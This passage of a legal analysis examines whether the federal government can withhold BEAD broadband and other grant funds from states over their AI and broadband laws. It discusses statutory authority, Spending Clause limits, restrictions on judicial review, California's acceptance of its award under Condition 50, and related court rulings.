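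Conway's point about leeway is strongest where NTIA is choosing technologies or deciding which non-deployment projects to fund. A power to exclude a state over laws unrelated to its project is much harder to find in the statute. Conway spoke the day after the signing, and he cautioned that the strength of a challenge would depend on how NTIA wrote the notice.

### Clear notice and relatedness

Under the pandemic tax cases, even a clear notice from NTIA that listed the forbidden laws before states applied would not be enough if states could not find the condition in the statute. As McGrail puts it, states must be able to identify the condition from the statute or from rules that the statute clearly authorizes. A court applying the clear-notice rule would then have to decide whether Congress let NTIA set conditions on AI policy, which is the same question as before. The government could cite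 the Second Circuit's decision on policing grants, where notice from the department was enough, but in that case Congress had required applicants to certify that they followed other "applicable" federal laws. BEAD has no comparable reference to state AI policy.

The timing is a further problem because states accepted their awards in 2024 without any AI condition. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Senator Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether the administration might impose such a condition on BEAD retroactively. Lutnick deferred answering, according to the Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank. A legislature considering a new law would also have to guess whether Commerce would find it "onerous", since a list of existing laws would give it little guidance.

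The relatedness test is also closely tied to the statutory question. McGrail reasoned that a judge who accepts that the AI condition serves BEAD's purposes will probably accept the same link under the Constitution. If the judge rejects that link, the states will win on the statute and the court won't need to decide the constitutional question. Conway thought the order's requirement to explain how state AI laws harm broadband was an attempt to meet the relatedness test.

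Bullock found that explanation hard to take seriously, because transparency rules for AI companies would hardly affect an internet provider's ability to build a network. The administration has a better argument about demand for broadband, which his objection doesn't address. But the condition undermines that goal too, because the withheld money could buy devices and training, which would bring networks new customers more directly than repealing an AI law would. Fierce Network reported that Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, wanted to spend his state's share on AI infrastructure and workforce training. Blair Levin, an analyst at New Street Research, warned that a fight over such money could delay the facilities the AI industry wants. Courts require so little under this test, however, that even a weak policy argument might satisfy it.

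### The coercion sum

West Virginia is among the states with the most to lose relative to their budgets. McGrail estimated its non-deployment money at about 2.8% of a $20.4 billion state budget, or roughly $570 million. The Medicaid money threatened in *NFIB* exceeded 10% of most states' budgets. Ten percent of West Virginia's budget would be more than $2 billion, and Medicaid money arrives every year, whereas the BEAD money would come only once. But 2.8% is more than five times the share that the Court found non-coercive in *Dole*.

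Although McGrail opposes the order, he expects the coercion claim to fail. He estimates that the most exposed states would lose 2 to 3% of annual spending, well below any loss the Supreme Court has found coercive.

Bullock considered the plan "arguably" coercive. The best argument for that view rests more on Chief Justice Roberts's objection to attaching new conditions to existing funding than on percentages. NTIA had already awarded this money, and a state could not protect it by declining new funding, as it could have under the last Senate draft. Yet a state that refused the new conditions would still keep its construction money. A court troubled by the late change would find it easier to rule that the state lacked notice than that it was coerced.

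### Getting a court to hear the case

Even with the better reading of the statute, states might struggle to get a court to rule on it. BEAD's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act removes the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily or beyond its powers. Congress gave the federal district court in Washington, D.C., exclusive power to review NTIA's decisions under BEAD. That court must uphold a decision unless it resulted from corruption, fraud or "undue means", or unless NTIA's head was partial, corrupt or guilty of misconduct.

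These grounds closely resemble those for setting aside a private arbitrator's award under the Federal Arbitration Act. That law has one more ground, which the BEAD statute omits, for arbitrators who "exceeded their powers". The omission helps the government because the states would accuse NTIA of exceeding its powers.

States could reply that the limits cover only decisions made "under this section", and that a decision Congress never authorized was not made under it. McGrail warned that this kind of claim is narrow. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court refused to allow it where a statute already provided another way to get review. The states would have to show that review limited to corruption and misconduct gives them no meaningful way to raise their objection.

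A constitutional claim may have a better chance of being heard than a statutory one, since courts are reluctant to read statutes as barring constitutional claims. This could make the Spending Clause more important than it is in McGrail's ranking of the arguments. To decide whether states had clear notice, a judge would have to determine what the BEAD statute authorizes, even if the judge could not hear a separate statutory claim. The government would presumably object that the states had relabeled a statutory claim as a constitutional one.

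Some states may prefer not to sue. Levin gave them a "material chance" of overturning the order, but thought they might give in to get the money sooner. He also expected them to press for a narrow definition of "onerous". Conway said states have historically tolerated program requirements they dislike. Bullock observed that the prospect of waiting years for the money could discourage a legislature from passing an AI law, even if the state would eventually win in court.

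### The missing notice

The 90 days ran out on March 11, 2026, without an AI notice. A few days earlier, NTIA had announced that it needed more time to review comments on how states might use the money. According to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026), Lutnick told senators in April that he expected a plan for the funds within two months. In June, Roth promised guidance "this summer".

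On September 3, NTIA instead announced a new construction round for homes and businesses it had recently identified as unserved. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) reported that the agency did not give the cost and left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance". The next day, the agency said this guidance would not come right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). By September 29, when six senators from both parties were pressing for an answer, NTIA had still issued neither the spending guidance nor the AI notice. News coverage since then has not reported the release of the notice or of Commerce's list of onerous laws.

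Without those documents, no state knows whether it is ineligible, and a court has no decision to review. The delay has also held up money for states that have passed no AI laws. About 160 state legislators from both parties asked the administration to release the money, Telecompetitor reported. A Senate bill would secure it for states regardless of their AI laws, according to Fierce Network's *New Senate bill wants to secure BEAD non-deployment funds*. In November, California accepted its construction award while disputing federal conditions that affect its other laws, such as net neutrality.

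The threat has not stopped states from legislating. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from June 2026, found that state lawmakers, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. The White House had not indicated that it was withholding money from any state over its AI laws. Illinois legislators had voted almost unanimously to make developers of advanced models hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own safety policies. The report attributed lawmakers' retreat from some broader proposals to earlier vetoes and objections from governors, not to the order.

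## Other federal grants, and how courts have treated similar conditions

The December 2025 executive order also puts grants unrelated to broadband at risk. Section 5(b) requires every federal agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it can attach a condition about state AI laws. To get the money, a state would have to refrain from enacting any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy. A state that already had such a law would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant.

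The idea came from the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, three weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium from its budget bill. The plan proposed withholding "AI-related" federal funding from states with "burdensome" AI rules and put the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, in charge. Section 5(b) goes further because it covers all discretionary grants, including those unrelated to AI.

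Bullock pointed out that agencies have no deadline for this review. As of June 2026, the White House had not indicated that it was withholding any grant over a state's AI laws, so arguments about section 5(b) still depend on predictions about the terms agencies might write.

### Formula grants and discretionary grants

An agency's power to add conditions depends on how Congress set up the grant. In a formula grant, Congress decides who qualifies and how to divide the money, as it did with BEAD. An agency that adds its own requirement is withholding money Congress assigned to the state. In a discretionary grant, Congress gives the agency a sum and a purpose, and the agency usually chooses recipients by competition. It has to reject some applicants, so a rejected state has a case only if the agency relied on a reason the law does not allow.

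Bullock estimated that federal grants to state and local governments total about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. He was using "discretionary" in the budgeting sense, to mean money that Congress appropriates each year, as opposed to mandatory programs such as Medicaid. Some of that money goes out by formula, including the Justice Department's main policing grant, so agencies can award less of it as they choose than his figure suggests.

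He expected that agencies could not use most discretionary grants to stop states from regulating AI, because Congress never imagined that use. But he thought some statutes might let an agency deny a state a grant "for almost any reason or for no reason at all". A few grants may also have a real connection to the administration's technology policy.

### The objections to the Action Plan, and the agencies' answer

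*The AI Action Plan and Federalism*, a constitutional analysis in the online law journal Just Security, found the plan's proposal vulnerable on clarity, relatedness and coercion. The White House had not defined "burdensome", and "AI-related" funding could include research, education technology, broadband or policing, so a state could not tell which grants it would lose for which laws. A state that regulated AI in hiring might lose an unrelated transportation grant for improving traffic flow. Whether the threat was coercive would depend on how much money the administration withheld and whether it cut programs that states already relied on.

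An agency could fix much of this when it wrote the terms of an actual grant, because a court would review those terms rather than the plan, which was a policy document. The agency could publish the terms before a competition opened, name the state laws it objected to, and apply the terms only to AI projects. The plan suggested tying the condition to the project in this way, since it asked agencies to limit funding where a state's AI rules might make the funded project less effective. Section 5(b) of the order has no such limit, so the traffic example is a better objection to the order than to the plan.

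The Senate's rejection of the moratorium kept a new condition out of the law, but it did not reduce the discretion that older statutes give agencies. Just Security's argument that the vote left "no doubt about Congress's intentions" is therefore too strong.

The agencies' best argument is that a competition is meant to select the applicants best able to carry out the grant's purpose. Suppose the Education Department offers money for trials of AI tutoring software. If one state forbids its schools to use such software, the department can sensibly prefer another state, and that preference is clearly related to the grant. Coercion is also hard to show, because a state cannot build its budget around a grant it may not win.

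The Ninth Circuit upheld this kind of preference in *City of Los Angeles v. Barr* (2019). The Justice Department had given extra points to applicants for a competitive police-hiring grant if they chose to focus on illegal immigration or agreed to cooperate with federal immigration officers. Los Angeles challenged the scoring and lost, partly because a city could still win a grant without those points. The kind of condition described in Section 5(b) would be stricter, because a state that kept enforcing its AI law would get nothing, however good its application.

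### Rulings on the administration's other conditions

Lawsuits over grant conditions used to be fairly rare. Since January 2025 the administration has imposed many new conditions without going through Congress, prompting scores of suits. The Justice Department has argued that the constitutional limits courts developed for conditions in statutes do not apply to conditions written by the executive. Some judges have agreed, while others have applied those limits without discussing the question. Even a judge who accepts this argument must still decide whether Congress authorized the condition.

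*California v. Department of Transportation* is the case that most resembles a dispute over section 5(b). After President Trump told agencies to keep federal funds from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, the department added a term to all of its grant agreements that required recipients to cooperate in enforcing immigration law. In November 2025 the federal district court in Rhode Island ruled for the states that had sued. Bullock reports that the court held that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily in violation of the Administrative Procedure Act, and violated the Spending Clause. He noted the following month that a higher court might still disagree. An appeals court could also affirm on the first ground alone, without deciding the Spending Clause question.

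In August 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel mostly upheld an injunction protecting the transportation and housing grants of dozens of local governments. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Panel Largely Upholds Block On Feds' Grant Terms*, the agencies had barred recipients from using the money to promote "gender ideology" or "illegal immigration", and the panel concluded that the agencies had likely overstepped their authority. The ruling is preliminary, but it should worry defenders of an AI condition because the agencies were restricting how recipients spent the grant, which Chief Justice Roberts treated in *NFIB* as easier to justify than a demand about a state's other policies.

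The Rhode Island court ruled against the administration again in November 2026. Law360's *DOJ Can't Tie State Grants To Immigration Enforcement* reported that the court permanently barred the Justice Department from tying public safety grants to states' cooperation on immigration enforcement and vacated those conditions as unlawful. The government has 60 days to appeal, so the outcome is not final.

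Bullock reads section 5(b) as covering grants that states already hold as well as future ones. Many federal awards, including those under BEAD, let an agency end a grant that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". An agency might try to use that clause against a state that passes an AI law. But in July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts held that the administration could not use a shift in policy to change the terms of existing grants retroactively and then cancel them, according to Law360's *Judge Says OMB Can't Change Grant Terms After Award*.

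The government has had more success in limiting what courts can order it to do. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), the Supreme Court let the department stop paying teacher-training grants while a suit continued. The majority thought claims for grant money probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract cases against the United States. *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (Guillén, August 2026) reports that an appeals court blocked a freeze on thousands of grants, some funded by the same 2021 act that created BEAD, but said agencies could not be forced to pay out the money. A state could therefore defeat an AI condition in court and still have to wait for its grant.

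The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026), which has exclusive power to review NTIA's BEAD decisions, described these hurdles in a case about another broadband law, the Digital Equity Act. It warned that plaintiffs in funding disputes face many threshold requirements and that "for many, these cannot be overcome". The Act provides $2.75 billion for a digital skills program that President Trump had tried to end. The judge held that the president could not cancel the program on his own, but agreed with the administration that using race as a factor in awarding the grants was unconstitutional, as Tribble (2026) reported in *Rural Americans Wait After Judge Delivers Mixed Ruling on Digital Equity Dollars*. The ruling helps states little because the government had conceded that the court could hear the case. It would have little reason to concede this over BEAD, where Congress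 restricted judicial review.

### Condition 50

BEAD awards already require states to stop enforcing some of their laws. NTIA issued new award terms on November 18, 2025, three weeks before the AI order. Under Condition 50 of NTIA's general terms for BEAD awards (2025), a state promises not to enforce certain broadband rules against any company that receives BEAD money. The promise covers rules that "directly or indirectly" regulate the rates and terms of internet service, as well as net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular sites or charging for faster delivery.

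The protection covers everything the company and its affiliates do in the state, including service that BEAD did not pay for. It lasts through about four years of construction and another ten years in which the federal government keeps an interest in the network. Each state must also copy the promise into its contracts with providers. NTIA's *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), a memo to the companies, calls the promise "an enforceable contractual right" and advises them not to sign any contract that changes the wording.

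California has the most to lose. Van Schewick (2026), in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections*, calculated that about 69% of the state's construction money would go to five national providers, led by Comcast with $400 million and AT&T with $331 million. California could no longer make Verizon offer low-income households a $20 monthly plan, which the state required when it approved Verizon's purchase of Frontier. It also could not enforce any new rules against these companies until about 2040.

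NTIA based the condition on its statutory power to issue guidance that ensures BEAD projects are carried out in a "timely and effective manner". It reasoned that price controls and net neutrality rules raise providers' costs and discourage investment, and cited economic studies that found less fiber investment where net neutrality rules applied. It extended the condition statewide because a company that loses money in Los Angeles might default on a rural project.

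NTIA also argued, less persuasively, that letting states regulate broadband rates would contradict Congress's intent because the BEAD statute forbids NTIA to regulate them. But a limit on a federal agency does not ordinarily limit the states. The statute also requires funded networks to offer a low-cost plan, so Congress did not object to every rule about price.

### California takes the money

NTIA sent California its award notice on August 31, 2026, for $1.42 billion to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. Governor Gavin Newsom had until November 1 to accept (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). Van Schewick, a Stanford law professor, had urged the state to challenge Condition 50 in court before accepting. California was the last state to accept its award (Johnson, 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*).

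The California Public Utilities Commission, which runs the program for the state, accepted the award in a letter dated November 2 that set out its objections. According to the Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026), the commission wrote that it was not agreeing to neglect its mandatory legal duties by taking the money, and that it could not bind other California authorities that enforce the rules. It said it would sign contracts with providers if and when the two sides resolved their disagreements. NTIA replied that the award terms "constitute the entire agreement", which would mean that the letter did not change them.

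In van Schewick's view, the letter preserves California's legal arguments without altering the terms. That seems right, but the state has put itself in a harder position than if it had sued first. NTIA can argue that California agreed knowingly, as *Pennhurst* requires, because the state read Condition 50, objected to it, and took the money anyway.

News outlets had not reported a suit over Condition 50 by early December 2026. California sued the Federal Communications Commission in November, but that case concerns AT&T's plan to retire copper telephone lines (Neenan, 2026, *California Sues FCC Over Copper Preemption Order*).

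The first ruling might come from a dispute with an internet provider. If New York enforced its price cap for low-income households against a company with BEAD money, the company could cite its contract as a defense. New York's broadband office said in May that all providers must follow the state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*. That case could let a court consider whether Condition 50 is valid without directly reviewing an NTIA decision. The government would probably argue that the limits on review still apply.

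The threat has already had an effect without any court ruling. Engadget's *Trump tells states they'll lose out on broadband fund* reported that California lawmakers withdrew a bill requiring $15 broadband plans after NTIA warned that the state could lose BEAD money.

### What a ruling would mean for an AI condition

Condition 50 is much easier to defend than a condition on AI laws because it targets rules that apply to the companies that build BEAD networks and affect what they earn from those networks. A state's rules on AI developers affect those companies only indirectly, through demand for broadband. NTIA also wrote Condition 50 into the award terms, but it has not yet issued the AI notice.

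If a court held that NTIA lacked authority for Condition 50, an AI condition on BEAD money would be very unlikely to survive, because an agency that cannot suspend a state's price rules for its own grantees could hardly suspend the state's rules for chatbots. If NTIA lost for lack of clear notice instead, states would learn less about whether an AI condition would survive. The commission called the terms vague, Neenan (2026) reported in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, and the phrase "directly or indirectly" also appeared in the pandemic tax condition that the Eleventh Circuit struck down. NTIA could try to avoid that problem by naming the forbidden laws in an AI notice, but the condition would still need a basis in the statute.

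Coercion is unlikely to decide either dispute. California's $1.42 billion is about 0.4% of one year's state budget, below the share at stake in *Dole*. The advocacy group Public Knowledge estimated that accepting Condition 50 could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040. That is a strong reason to refuse the grant, but it does not show that the state had no choice.

If NTIA wins, the effect on AI conditions would depend mostly on the court's reasoning. A ruling that upheld Condition 50 because price rules threaten the finances of BEAD providers would have little bearing on AI laws, which mostly regulate other companies. It would help the administration defend an AI condition if the judge held more broadly that NTIA's power to issue guidance covers any state law the agency thinks harmful to broadband, or that award terms give states enough notice even when the statute doesn't mention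 the condition.

The court might also dismiss the case under the BEAD statute's limits on judicial review. That would leave open whether either condition was lawful, but it would be a serious setback for states with AI laws, because NTIA could rely on the same limits if it withheld their non-deployment funds.
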